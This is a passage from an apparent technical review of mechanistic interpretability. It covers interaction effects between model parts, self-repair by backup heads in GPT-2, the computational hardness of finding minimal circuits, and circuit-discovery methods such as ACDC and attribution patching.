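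They also repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which the resulting circuits disagreed. Using both directions instead of noising alone reduced the average disagreement by the following numbers of edges on the name task:

| Size of circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edges | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 edges | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 edges | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

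The pattern fits the explanation, since EAP finds no OR edges under noising and so involves no arbitrary choice, whereas the other two methods keep one edge of a gate more or less by chance. But the combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as the noising circuits did, apart from those found with EAP, and Chen and colleagues concede that the benefit is largely theoretical. The labels also depend on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds of edge and EdgePruning found mostly ADDER edges, so the proportions are little guide to GPT-2 itself. If one of the two circuits is much larger than the other, many ADDER edges get the wrong label. The rule would also mislabel XOR edges as ADDER edges, because each one changes the output in both directions, even though replacing both changes nothing.

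Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive what separates the two directions without assuming any gates. For a part M,

noising effect = output(clean run) − output(clean run with M corrupted)

denoising effect = output(corrupted run with M clean) − output(corrupted run)

The denoising effect is M's effect when the rest of the model is already corrupted. Denoising minus noising is therefore the pairwise interaction between M and the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, the name mover head 9 in layer 9 has a denoising effect of 2.575 and a noising effect of 0.294. Its interaction with the rest of the model is about +2.28, which is positive, as it would be for an OR.

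Both failures appear in the full ranking of GPT-2's 144 heads. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising misses most of another group, nine heads that help the model detect a repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 (the size of the known circuit) by noising, but only one does by denoising. The corrupted prompts contain three different names, so these heads have no repetition to detect, and restoring one of them has no effect.

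Using more similar prompts would reduce the disagreement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is no larger than the product of three quantities: how far the corruption moves M, how far it moves everything that bypasses M, and how sharply the later layers curve between the runs. When the corruption only swaps the two names, the rank correlation between noising and denoising is 0.919. With three different names it is 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it is 0.15. However, when the names are only swapped, the noising ranking drops all four induction heads (heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern) from the top 26, including one that ranked second with the other prompts. Analysts can make interactions small by choosing prompts that hardly engage the mechanism, but doing so is little improvement.

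### Patching and zeroing the same parts

Patching measures how much a set's contribution differs between two inputs, while zeroing measures its contribution on one of them, though many studies treat the two as interchangeable. Suppose a part adds 5 points to the score on one prompt and 4 on another. Patching its value from one prompt into the other changes the score by 1, while zeroing it changes the score by 4 or 5. If the part instead adds 1 point on one prompt and −1 on the other, patching changes the score by 2 and zeroing changes it by only 1. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other.

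Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, compared the two on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using five pairs of Mary-and-John prompts with the two people's roles swapped within each pair. For each pair, a greedy search over 364 parts (336 heads and 28 MLPs) picked the six that best restored the first prompt's score when their activations were copied from the first prompt into a run on the second. Khemais then zeroed the same six parts.

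| Names | Score difference restored by patching | Gap between patching and zeroing | Score difference left after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.245 |
| Alice/Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.224 |
| Sarah/Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.168 |
| Anna/Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.761 |
| Lucy/Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.396 |

The first and last columns are fractions of the original difference between the two prompts' scores. The two effects differed in every case, by 0.224 to 0.852. In the most striking case, Anna and Mike, copying six parts restores the whole difference, so those parts are enough to transfer the answer. But zeroing them on both prompts leaves 76 percent of the difference in place, so other parts of the model evidently carry it too.

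The test covers one task and five prompt pairs, and the search chose the sets for their patching effect, which favours patching in the comparison. The two operations also differ in more than the replacement value. The patching here is denoising, while zeroing starts from the clean run, so the numbers don't show how much of the gap comes from each difference. (The way the analyst performs the removal makes no difference, at least for a single part: overwriting its output with zeros and editing its weights to produce zeros give identical values throughout the network.)

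Three of the five sets contained both a head and an MLP. In each of these, Khemais zeroed one head and one MLP, separately and together, and computed their interaction as in the four-case table. The sizes of the three interactions were 0.066, 0.124 and 0.327 times the sum of the sizes of the two separate effects. No simple rule predicted the interaction's sign from the separate effects, and Khemais argues that none should be expected. The interaction depends on how the first change travels through the intervening layers and how sensitive the second part is to what arrives, and the separate effects don't contain this information.

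### Sets of three or more

With three parts, subtracting the individual effects from the joint effect is no longer enough, because some of the remainder may belong to pairs. The remedy is to add and subtract the effects of all the subsets:

I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × e(T)

Here |S| is the number of parts in S, and the empty set has an effect of zero. This is the *Möbius transform*. For a single part I(S) is just its effect, for a pair it is the interaction defined earlier, and for three parts it is

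I(ABC) = e(ABC) − e(AB) − e(AC) − e(BC) + e(A) + e(B) + e(C)

The transform can also be reversed by summing I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of S, which gives e(S). Each term contains only the part of the effect that smaller subsets don't account for. If A, B and C are redundant, so that the output drops from 1 to 0 only when all three are removed, then I(ABC) = 1 and every other term is zero.

The terms are harder to interpret when influential sets overlap. In the forest of five trees that all vote "yes", replacing any three trees can reverse the result, so each of the ten sets of three has a term of +1. A set of four contains four such triples, whose terms add up to 4, but replacing all four trees has a total effect of only 1, so the set's own term is −3. The term for all five trees is +6. Together the terms sum to 10 − 15 + 6 = 1, the effect of replacing all five trees. No tree uses another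 tree's output, so these large, alternating terms come entirely from the majority vote, with no separate mechanism behind the −3 or the +6. If the forest averaged its trees' predictions instead, every term for a set of two or more trees would be zero.

In a neural network, the interaction between groups can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of the 26 heads in GPT-2's name circuit with values from prompts that had three different names, and the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell by 4.75 points. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the lead by only 3.68 points, and the drop was smaller than with the circuit alone on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. Replacing only the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5. The other heads add 1.44 points to the correct name's lead when the circuit is intact,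 but subtract 1.08 when the circuit's activations have been replaced.

Calculating every term for k parts takes 2ᵏ runs per input, counting the clean run. The eleven name movers and backups need 2,048 runs, and a set of twenty parts needs about a million. Errors also grow, because I(S) combines almost 2ᵏ measured values. If each value had an independent error of the same typical size, the error in the ten-part term would be about 32 times that size. Methods for estimating many interactions from fewer runs are part of the search for influential sets, but for a single known set, another method takes less computation.

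Gong and colleagues use this option to measure how a part u interacts with a known set S. They compare u's effect in the intact model with its effect after removing S. The difference, e(S and u) − e(S) − e(u), is exactly the sum of all the terms that link u to one or more parts in S. Beyond the intact run and the run without S, each candidate u needs only two more runs. The sum doesn't show which members of S are responsible, and positive and negative terms may cancel.

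### Sharing a set's effect among its members

Analysts often want one number for each part instead of a long list of terms. The Shapley value, which Datta and colleagues used for inputs in 2016, provides one. As *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) explains, its average over orders is the same as dividing each interaction term equally among its members:

Shapley value of i = sum over all sets T that contain i of I(T) / |T|

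In the four-case table, A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.5 under the sum of halves, under AND (1 − ½) and under OR (0 + ½). An analyst therefore can't tell from these values whether removing one part would halve the output (sum of halves), reduce it to zero (AND) or leave it unchanged (OR). Under XOR, both values are zero.

The analyst also can't find the effect of a smaller set by adding up its members' Shapley values. In the five-tree forest, each tree has a value of 0.2, so adding the values gives two trees a joint influence of 0.4 and three trees 0.6, but the actual figures are 0 and 1. Shapley values do add up to the effect of the whole set, so they are a reasonable way to divide credit, but they are unsuitable for finding which smaller sets can change the answer.

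*Shapley interaction indices* apply the same averaging to groups. For a pair, the analyst measures the interaction repeatedly, each time with a different selection of the other parts already replaced, and takes a weighted average. According to *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025), Murofushi and Soneda introduced an index for pairs in 1993 and Grabisch extended it to groups of any size in 1997. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives a general formula for indices of this kind, which differ only in the weights. With the standard Shapley weights, the index for a group S is

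index(S) = sum over all sets T that contain S of I(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

If A, B and C can each substitute for the others, A and B have an interaction of 0 when C is present and 1 when C is removed. The index averages these two values and gives the pair ½.

The indices for single parts and groups don't add up to the joint effect. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes two later versions that restore this property in different ways. Shapley–Taylor indices keep the exact terms for smaller groups and push everything above a chosen size down onto groups of that size. n-Shapley values keep the original index for the largest groups in the report and adjust the smaller ones to make the total come out right. Applied to the three backups, with pairs as the largest groups, they give these results:

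| Method | Each single part | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius terms | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | ⅓ | not reported | not reported |
| Shapley–Taylor indices | 0 | ⅓ | not reported |
| n-Shapley values | −⅙ | ½ | not reported |

Every row adds up to 1 over the three parts, three pairs and one triple. Replacing any single part or pair has no effect, but only the first row shows this. The negative value in the last row offsets the excess given to the pairs and doesn't mean that a part harms the output. The problem arises when a report covers only interactions smaller than the largest real one. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) shows that for a set of two parts, the common indices for pairs equal the Möbius terms.

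Joint effects can also be reported separately for each set size instead of being divided among a set's members. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021), in *Influence decompositions for neural network attribution*, do this for a model's inputs, grouping influence by how many inputs must change together to alter the classification. They show that changing only a few inputs at a time leaves some important properties of a model undetected. The same grouping would work for internal parts. In the five-tree forest, it would show no influence from sets of one or two trees and full influence from sets of three, which describes a majority vote much better than an influence of 0.2 per tree.

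### Backup heads and self-repair

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reports that by 2019 researchers had found they could remove most of a transformer's attention heads without a catastrophic loss of performance. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues gave a detailed example of this redundancy in GPT-2's name circuit. They removed the name movers as a group and looked for other heads whose direct effect on the answer then exceeded 2 percent. They found eight backup heads, only four of which behaved like name movers. The same year, researchers studying other language models described the *Hydra effect*, in which later layers compensate for a missing attention layer. Researchers now call such compensation self-repair.

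In newer work, Gong and colleagues measured the compensation directly. When they removed the three name movers, the eight backups' direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise caused the repair, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.57 points. Holding the backups' outputs fixed gives better evidence than removing them, because removal would also eliminate whatever they contribute in the intact model.

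Gong and colleagues' conditional test also identified most of the backups without using the known labels. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that looked only at the intact model. They then repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The figure dropped to 40 percent, a little worse than chance, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. The response is also not a side effect of the network's normalisation step, which rescales everything after a removal. With the scale held fixed, the backups kept about 80 percent of their increase.

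The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests on GPT-2, the heads with the largest increases tended to be those that carried the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other language models, adding the chosen heads to a circuit for repeated sequences worked better than adding random heads. Adding the chosen heads worked better than adding the next-strongest heads of the same type in five of the eight.

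"Backup" turns out to cover several kinds of behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup head's effect with the name movers intact and then with their activations corrupted:

- Three of the four heads that behave like name movers have about the same effect either way. They contribute in parallel with the name movers and don't respond to their loss.
- Head 2 in layer 10 is nearly dormant at first, and its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31.
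- Head 2 in layer 11 works against the right answer in the intact model, with an effect of −0.36. Once the name movers are gone, it helps by 0.24.

Gong and colleagues report the backups' direct contribution as a group total, which conceals these differences. Only the second kind matches the usual picture of a spare part that switches on. The third looks more like the opposition that Ahmad and colleagues consider the usual source of self-repair. In a true-or-false task, they found one neuron in the language model Qwen2.5-7B that lowered the correct verdict's lead by 5.7 points in the intact model. As they reversed the signal in the two main neurons more and more strongly, it came to raise the lead by as much as 8.7. (The largest reversals went far beyond the neurons' natural values.)

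The same experiments show why sets matter even for studying repair. Three of the four models relied on two main neurons. Weakening both changed the later parts of the model more than weakening either alone, and for small changes the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the untouched neuron, which still carries part of the signal when only the other is weakened.

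If compensation is already present in the intact model, its strength might be visible in the weights before anyone removes anything. Ahmad and colleagues compared what the main neurons write into the residual stream with what each later part is set up to read from it. Across 81 later parts in the four models, the closeness of this match had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the strength of the measured response. An analyst can therefore use the match as a quick way to choose which parts to include in a joint test. It doesn't give the sign of the response, so only the intervention can show whether a part opposes the main neurons or passes their signal on.

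## Why the number of candidate sets is exponential, and when that makes the search hard

An analyst who already suspects a particular set can measure its effect with a few runs. Usually, though, nobody knows which set to measure. Each of n parts is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ candidate sets, and every extra part doubles the number. The number of sets with exactly k members is

C(n, k) = n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1) / k!

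where k! = 1 × 2 × … × k. For small k this grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Doubling the number of parts gives roughly four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples. The table gives the numbers for a transformer with 96 attention heads and one with 1,024, along with the time needed to try them all at 100 tests per second. A test here means replacing one set of heads on one prompt and running the model.

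| Candidate sets | Number | Time at 100 tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of 96 heads | 4,560 | 46 seconds |
| Triples of 96 heads | 142,880 | 24 minutes |
| Sets of ten out of 96 heads | about 1.1 × 10¹³ | 3,600 years |
| All subsets of 96 heads | about 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ years |
| Pairs of 1,024 heads | 523,776 | 87 minutes |
| Triples of 1,024 heads | about 178 million | 21 days |

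Most measurements average over many prompts. With 1,000 prompts per set, testing the pairs in the larger model takes two months, and testing the triples takes 57 years. Faster hardware would make the triples manageable, but it barely helps with a search through all subsets. At 100 tests per second, a computer can test every subset of 23 parts once in a day, and one a thousand times faster could do the same for 33 parts.

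A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A list of 96 positive and negative numbers has 7.9 × 10²⁸ subsets, but we can find the one with the largest total by keeping only the positive numbers. The difficulty depends on how much we can learn about the other sets by testing one.

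### When a few tests settle every set

If effects add up, so that e(S) is the sum of the effects of the members of S, then n measurements determine the effect of every subset. For 96 heads, this takes 96 tests plus the clean run, and the strongest set of ten consists of the ten heads with the largest separate effects. If heads also interact in pairs but never in larger groups, the analyst must also test the 4,560 pairs, for a total of 4,656 tests. Adding up the Möbius terms then gives the effect of any larger set. Allowing interactions among three heads raises the total to 147,536 tests, which still takes only 25 minutes.

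These savings depend on which output the analyst records. In the earlier two-neuron network, an analyst who records how zeroing each neuron separately changes the score can predict the effect of zeroing both, but one who records only the yes-or-no answer learns nothing about the pair from the two single tests.

### Monotonicity and deletion

Often the answer is all that matters. Call a set *effective* if replacing it changes the model's answer. *Monotonicity* is the assumption that enlarging a set never undoes its effect, so every set that contains an effective set is also effective. Under this assumption, a simple deletion procedure works:

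1. Start with the set of all n parts and check that it is effective.
2. Go through the parts one by one, each time testing the current set without that part.
3. If the smaller set is still effective, drop the part for good. Otherwise keep it.

In the forest of five trees that all vote "yes", the procedure drops tree 1 and then tree 2, because changing the remaining votes still reverses the result. It keeps trees 3, 4 and 5, because changing only two votes does not. With 96 heads, the procedure takes 97 tests, or about a second.

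Removing any member of the final set makes it ineffective. If the procedure kept part i, then the current set without i was not effective when the procedure tested i. The final set without i is a subset of that set, so by monotonicity it is not effective either. The same argument applies to removing several members at once.

If the effective set is small, the analyst can use fewer tests by ordering the parts and using binary search to find the shortest initial stretch that is effective. The last part in that stretch must be a member of the set. Keeping that part in place and repeating the search finds the next member, so finding a set of three among 96 heads takes about 21 tests.

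*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves the corresponding result for circuits. A circuit consists of the parts that the analyst does not alter, so monotonicity here means that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Without this assumption, one pass of deletion may leave parts that have since become removable. Repeated passes, which take up to about n² tests in all, produce a circuit from which no single part can be removed without making it unfaithful, though removing two parts at once may still leave it faithful.

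Real models can violate monotonicity. In GPT-2, replacing the name circuit lowered the correct name's lead by more than replacing all 144 heads did. If the threshold for "effective" lies between the two drops, the circuit is effective but the full set of heads isn't, so deletion would stop at its first step without finding anything.

Hadad and colleagues also identify conditions that guarantee monotonicity. They let the values of the replaced parts range over a continuous region, rather than fixing each one, and count a circuit as faithful only if its output stays within a tolerance of the model's throughout that region. The region must include the values that the parts take on the inputs of interest, and any mixture of permitted values must also be permitted. Roughly speaking, adding a part to the circuit then leaves fewer ways to disturb it, so a faithful circuit stays faithful.

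This makes each test much slower, because the analyst has to prove that the circuit stays faithful for infinitely many values. Hadad and colleagues did this with software that verifies properties of neural networks. For a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 pictures, a search that certified the circuit over a region of replacement values took about 90 minutes, compared with a tenth of a second when zero was the only replacement value. But only 46 percent of the circuits from the quick search remained faithful over the whole region. These figures cover only replacement values, and the guarantee of monotonicity also requires certifying the circuit over a region of inputs.

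### The smallest set

Deletion finds an effective set that would stop being effective if it lost any member, but this set may be much larger than the smallest effective set. Finding the smallest one can take a huge number of tests even when monotonicity holds. Suppose every set with more than k members is effective, no set with fewer than k members is, and only one set of exactly k members, T, is effective. This arrangement is monotone. Tests of larger or smaller sets give the same results whichever set T is, so they don't help find it. The analyst has to try the sets of size k one by one, up to C(n, k) of them. For 96 heads and k = 10, this could take 3,600 years.

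In this example, the analyst loses little by giving up, because deletion quickly finds a set of at most eleven. But deletion can miss the minimum by more. Let T have ten members again, and let a set be effective if it contains T or has more than 20 members. Deletion will usually return a set of 21. To find an effective set no more than twice the minimum size, the analyst must test a set of at most 20 members that contains T. A set of 20 contains 184,756 sets of ten, so covering all 1.1 × 10¹³ possibilities for T takes at least 61 million tests, or about a week.

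Without monotonicity, a single set may have an effect only when exactly its members are changed, so every other test gives the same negative result. If the analyst knows that the set has k members, the search again takes up to about C(n, k) tests, and if its size is unknown, it can take nearly 2ⁿ.

A single neuron can produce this behavior. Suppose every part has the value 1 until the analyst zeroes it, and let z be the number of zeroed parts inside T and w the number outside T. The neuron max(0, z − w − (k − 1)) outputs 1 when the analyst zeroes exactly T, and 0 otherwise. However, someone who can read the weights can find T without any tests, because the parts in T have weights of the opposite sign to the rest, so the counts above apply only to an analyst who learns about the model by intervening on it. Whether access to the weights makes the search easy in general is a question for complexity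 theory.

### What NP-hardness means

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, "Can zeroing at most ten neurons change the answer on this input?" is in NP, because running the network once with a proposed set of neurons zeroed shows whether the answer changes. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists, but this is unproved.

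To prove that a problem is NP-hard, researchers show that it contains another NP-hard problem in disguise. For example, a town wants to put cameras at junctions so that every road has a camera at one end or the other, using as few cameras as possible. This is the *vertex cover* problem, and it is NP-hard. We can turn the map into a neural network:

- Each junction has a neuron with the value 1.
- Each road has a neuron with the value max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the values of the neurons at its two ends. It is on only while both of them are.
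- The network answers "yes" if at least one road neuron is on.

Suppose an analyst may zero only junction neurons. The answer changes to "no" exactly when the neuron for at least one end of every road has been zeroed, so the smallest set that changes the answer also gives the placement that uses the fewest cameras. A fast algorithm that always found such sets would therefore solve the town's problem too. The smallest set isn't easy to find, even though the network is monotone and its weights are visible.

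An NP-hard problem can still have a fast algorithm when some quantity is small. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if the faster-than-polynomial part of the running time depends only on that quantity, such as the number k of cameras. Vertex cover has this property. The algorithm picks any road with no camera at either end. One of the two ends must get a camera, so the algorithm tries each in turn. All the cameras are placed after at most k such choices, so there are at most 2ᵏ sequences of choices to explore. For ten cameras that is 1,024 sequences, whatever the size of the town, whereas a town with 1,000 junctions has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten junctions.

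Finding a *clique*, a group of k people who all know one another, seems to lack any such shortcut. Researchers call a problem *W[1]-hard* if it is at least as hard as clique in this sense. Analysts measuring joint influence often hope that the set they want is small, which helps a lot if the search resembles vertex cover. If it resembles clique, the exponent in the running time probably still grows with the size of the set.

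Some problems appear to be harder than anything in NP because checking a proposed solution is itself hard. For example, suppose we want to know whether any circuit of at most 100 neurons agrees with the model on every possible input. We have to choose a circuit and then check it on all the inputs. Problems of this form belong to a class called *Σ₂ᵖ*. Checking whether one given circuit agrees with the model on every input is a problem in *coNP*, the class in which a single counterexample is enough to prove that the answer is no.

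### Results for circuits in neural networks

Adolfi and colleagues classified a long list of questions about circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a separate part. Their main results include these:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the model's output on a given input? | NP-hard |
| Is there one that does so on every possible input? | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
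| Can zeroing at most u neurons change the output on a given input? | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most u neurons change the output on given inputs? | NP-hard |
| Find a circuit of any size that works on a given input, and one neuron it cannot lose | polynomial time |
| Find a set of any size to patch, and one neuron it cannot lose | polynomial time |
| Which neurons respond preferentially to a given concept? | polynomial time |

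Several of the hardness proofs turn a clique problem into a network, much as our example did with the town's cameras. They therefore also show that small numbers may not help. Adolfi and colleagues considered the depth and width of the model, the sizes of its weights and biases, and the same features of the requested circuit. Many of the questions remain W[1]-hard when features such as depth are small, so making a network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. (If the total number of neurons is small, of course, the analyst can simply try everything.)

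Accepting approximate answers doesn't remove the difficulty either, at least for the five kinds of approximation studied. The first allows the circuit to exceed the smallest size by a fixed number of neurons. The second lets the analyst get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size by spending more time. The other three allow the algorithm to fail on a few inputs, to be right only with high probability, or to be always right but only usually fast. Under standard assumptions, none of these is possible for the hard versions of the circuit questions. The results leave open whether a fast algorithm could guarantee some fixed ratio, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size.

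Binary search solves the tractable circuit question in the table. The analyst puts the neurons in order and looks for a point where adding one more neuron makes the circuit work. Such a point must exist because the empty circuit fails and the full model works. Adolfi and colleagues show that the number of tests is proportional to the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a million neurons need about 20 tests. The search does not require monotonicity, but the circuit it finds may contain many useless neurons. If the neuron that completes the circuit is number 900,000 in the order, the circuit has 900,000 members, and only that one is known to matter.

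They also suggest that some published circuits look faithful in tests and then fail elsewhere partly because it is easy to find a circuit that works on the inputs at hand but much harder to find one that works on all inputs. This explanation is plausible, but the theorems can't show that it accounts for the failures in any particular study.

Models with loops can be harder still. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) studies circuits like those in biological brains, where signals can return to the neurons that sent them. It shows that finding the smallest group of neurons sufficient for a behavior is PSPACE-hard, even if the group found may be larger than the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes NP and Σ₂ᵖ. The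 result has little bearing on ordinary feedforward networks, which compute their output in a single pass.

### The effect of depth, and of claims about every input

Complexity theorists had already studied similar questions about sets of inputs. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three kinds of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs:

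| Question about one input to the model | Decision tree | Single-layer network | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k input values reverse the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these input values settle the answer, whatever the others are? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Are there k or fewer input values that settle the answer? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

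A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. The single-layer network is easy because it adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold, so the analyst can rank the inputs by how far each would move the total and take the top k. A second layer can combine inputs in ways that this ranking misses.

Even with the ranking, some questions about a single-layer network remain hard. With some inputs fixed, counting exactly how many settings of the others give a "yes" is as hard for a single-layer network as for a multilayer one, whereas a decision tree allows a fast exact count. An efficient algorithm can approximate the count for a single-layer network, but no comparable guarantee is possible for a multilayer network under standard assumptions.

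Depth also matters, though in a subtler way than the table suggests. All the hardness results for multilayer networks hold with only a few layers, so NP-hardness can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer scale, an infinite hierarchy of complexity classes built on the same idea as W[1], and returned to the problem of deciding whether changing at most k inputs can reverse the answer. They showed that for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the problem is at least as hard as level t of the hierarchy and no harder than level 3t + 7. With 6 layers (t = 1), the problem is therefore no harder than level 10, while with 36 layers (t = 11) it is at least as hard as level 11. If each level really is harder than the one below, as researchers believe, the problem is strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6.

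This fits with the finding that shallow networks are hard to search. The problem for 6 layers is already at least as hard as the lowest level at which fixed-parameter algorithms are thought to be impossible, and deeper networks add further difficulty. However, the result doesn't show a difference in difficulty between 6 layers and 12, and it assumes that the weights have few digits relative to the number of neurons.

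*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies when a sensor or data field can be removed from a fixed system without changing any required decision. To show that a field is needed, it is enough to find two situations that look the same without it but require different decisions. Proving that the field is unnecessary means ruling out every such pair. If the system is given as a compact program instead of a full table, deciding whether fields can be removed is coNP-complete, even for a single field and two possible decisions.

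When all combinations of values can occur, there is only one smallest set of fields to keep, which contains every field that can make a difference on its own. If some combinations never occur, there may be several such sets. For example, if two fields always agree, either can be dropped but not both. The auditor must then choose a set and check every pair of situations, and the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Simas studies inputs, but the same difficulty arises inside a model, because internal parts often duplicate one another on real inputs. The five stand-ins for race in the loan example always agree, so each looks unnecessary as long as the others remain.

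How much an analyst must prove depends on which inputs the claim covers. Simas gives the example of a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct test images, 11 blocks were enough to determine every prediction. Across all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion, determining every prediction took 15. The audit could establish this without checking each image because the tree had only 121 leaves, each covering a box of possible images, and it was enough to compare boxes with different predictions. Many of the 4.3 billion images look nothing like handwriting, so someone who cares only about plausible digits might need fewer blocks.

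A claim about averages is much easier to check. With 10,000 random pairs of inputs, an analyst can estimate to within about one percentage point how often replacing a set changes the output. At 100 tests per second, that takes less than two minutes per set. The estimate can't rule out rare exceptions, but most questions about influence don't require ruling them out.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open about trained models

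If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem. The proofs use networks designed to be difficult, like the one built from a street map, whereas a trained network gets its weights by gradual adjustment to data. A trained network may be easier to search, because its parts interact mostly in small groups or because a few tests give good clues about where to look. But training could also produce redundancy too complex for any practical method to handle, and the theorems don't rule out either possibility.

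Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers still know little about the problems they face, so it is safest to ask what can be solved without extra assumptions. They also think experimental results suggest that real problems are at least this hard, since existing methods often disagree and find unfaithful circuits. This evidence is weak because two searches may also disagree when they keep different edges of the same OR gate, which shows only that there were several equally good answers. Barceló and colleagues regard the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their own analysis and would prefer to identify the features that make a model hard to interpret in practice.

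There is some direct evidence that hard problems can have easy cases. Hadad and colleagues relate faithful circuits to *blocking sets*, which are groups of parts whose replacement can break any circuit that leaves them all out. A faithful circuit must therefore include at least one member of every blocking set. Under monotonicity, the smallest collection of parts that does this is also the smallest faithful circuit. In the forest of five trees, any three trees form a blocking set because changing their votes reverses the result. A circuit that includes a tree from every group of three can leave out at most two trees, so the smallest circuit has three.

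Finding this smallest collection is NP-complete in general, but modern solvers can often find it quickly. In tests on small image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of at most three parts, which gave a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the circuit found by ordinary deletion matched this bound exactly, proving that it was the smallest possible. However, the networks were far smaller than a language model, and the blocking-set method was the slowest of their methods.

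Similar checks would be informative in larger models. An analyst could estimate the effects of single parts and pairs, use them to predict the effects of randomly chosen larger sets, and then measure those sets. Accurate predictions would suggest that the effects of most of the 2ⁿ sets can be predicted from single parts and pairs. To test monotonicity, the analyst could choose random effective sets, add random parts and count how often the effect disappears. If it never disappears in 300 trials, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. But neither check can rule out a single exceptional set among 10¹³, which is the kind of case behind the worst-case counts.

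For a small enough group of parts, the analyst can test every subset to measure how often deletion misses the smallest set and by how much. Twenty heads have about a million subsets, which take roughly three hours to test on one prompt at 100 tests per second. Repeating this with groups of 12, 16 and 20 heads, and in models of different sizes, would show whether the gap grows. If a model's smallest effective sets were easy to find at every group size, that would be good evidence against worst-case behavior in that range, though the trend might not continue to 96 or 1,024 heads.

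## Searching for influential sets in neural networks

Researchers searching real networks usually give up on finding the smallest set with certainty. They make an assumption about how the parts combine, which lets them test or score far fewer than 2ⁿ sets. Most methods look for a circuit, a small set of parts that preserves the behavior when everything else is corrupted. A circuit can differ from the set whose replacement would change the answer. If two heads are interchangeable, either one is enough for a circuit, but changing the answer requires replacing both.

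### Removing connections one at a time

Arthur Conmy and colleagues published ACDC, the greedy edge search mentioned earlier, in 2023. Its name is short for automatic circuit discovery. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the loop:

1. Put the corrupted value on one edge, while all the edges removed so far stay corrupted.
2. Measure how much this changes the output, usually with KL divergence.
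3. If the change is below a threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it and go on to the next edge.

The search needs one run per edge for each prompt. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges, so at 100 runs per second a search over 1,000 prompts takes a little more than a day.

ACDC avoids enumeration in the same way as the deletion procedure for monotone models, by assuming that an edge that can be removed now will not be needed later. It partly accounts for joint effects, because earlier removals stay in place. But it keeps only one edge of an OR gate, and the search order determines which one. ACDC can also miss large groups of weak edges. With a threshold of 0.0001, it would accept 9,000 removals that each raise the divergence by slightly less than that, even though together they raise it by almost 0.9.

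### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces the thousands of runs with a calculation. Let a be a part's activation in one run and a + δ its activation in the other. The estimated effect of the replacement is

estimated effect = (gradient of the output with respect to a) · δ

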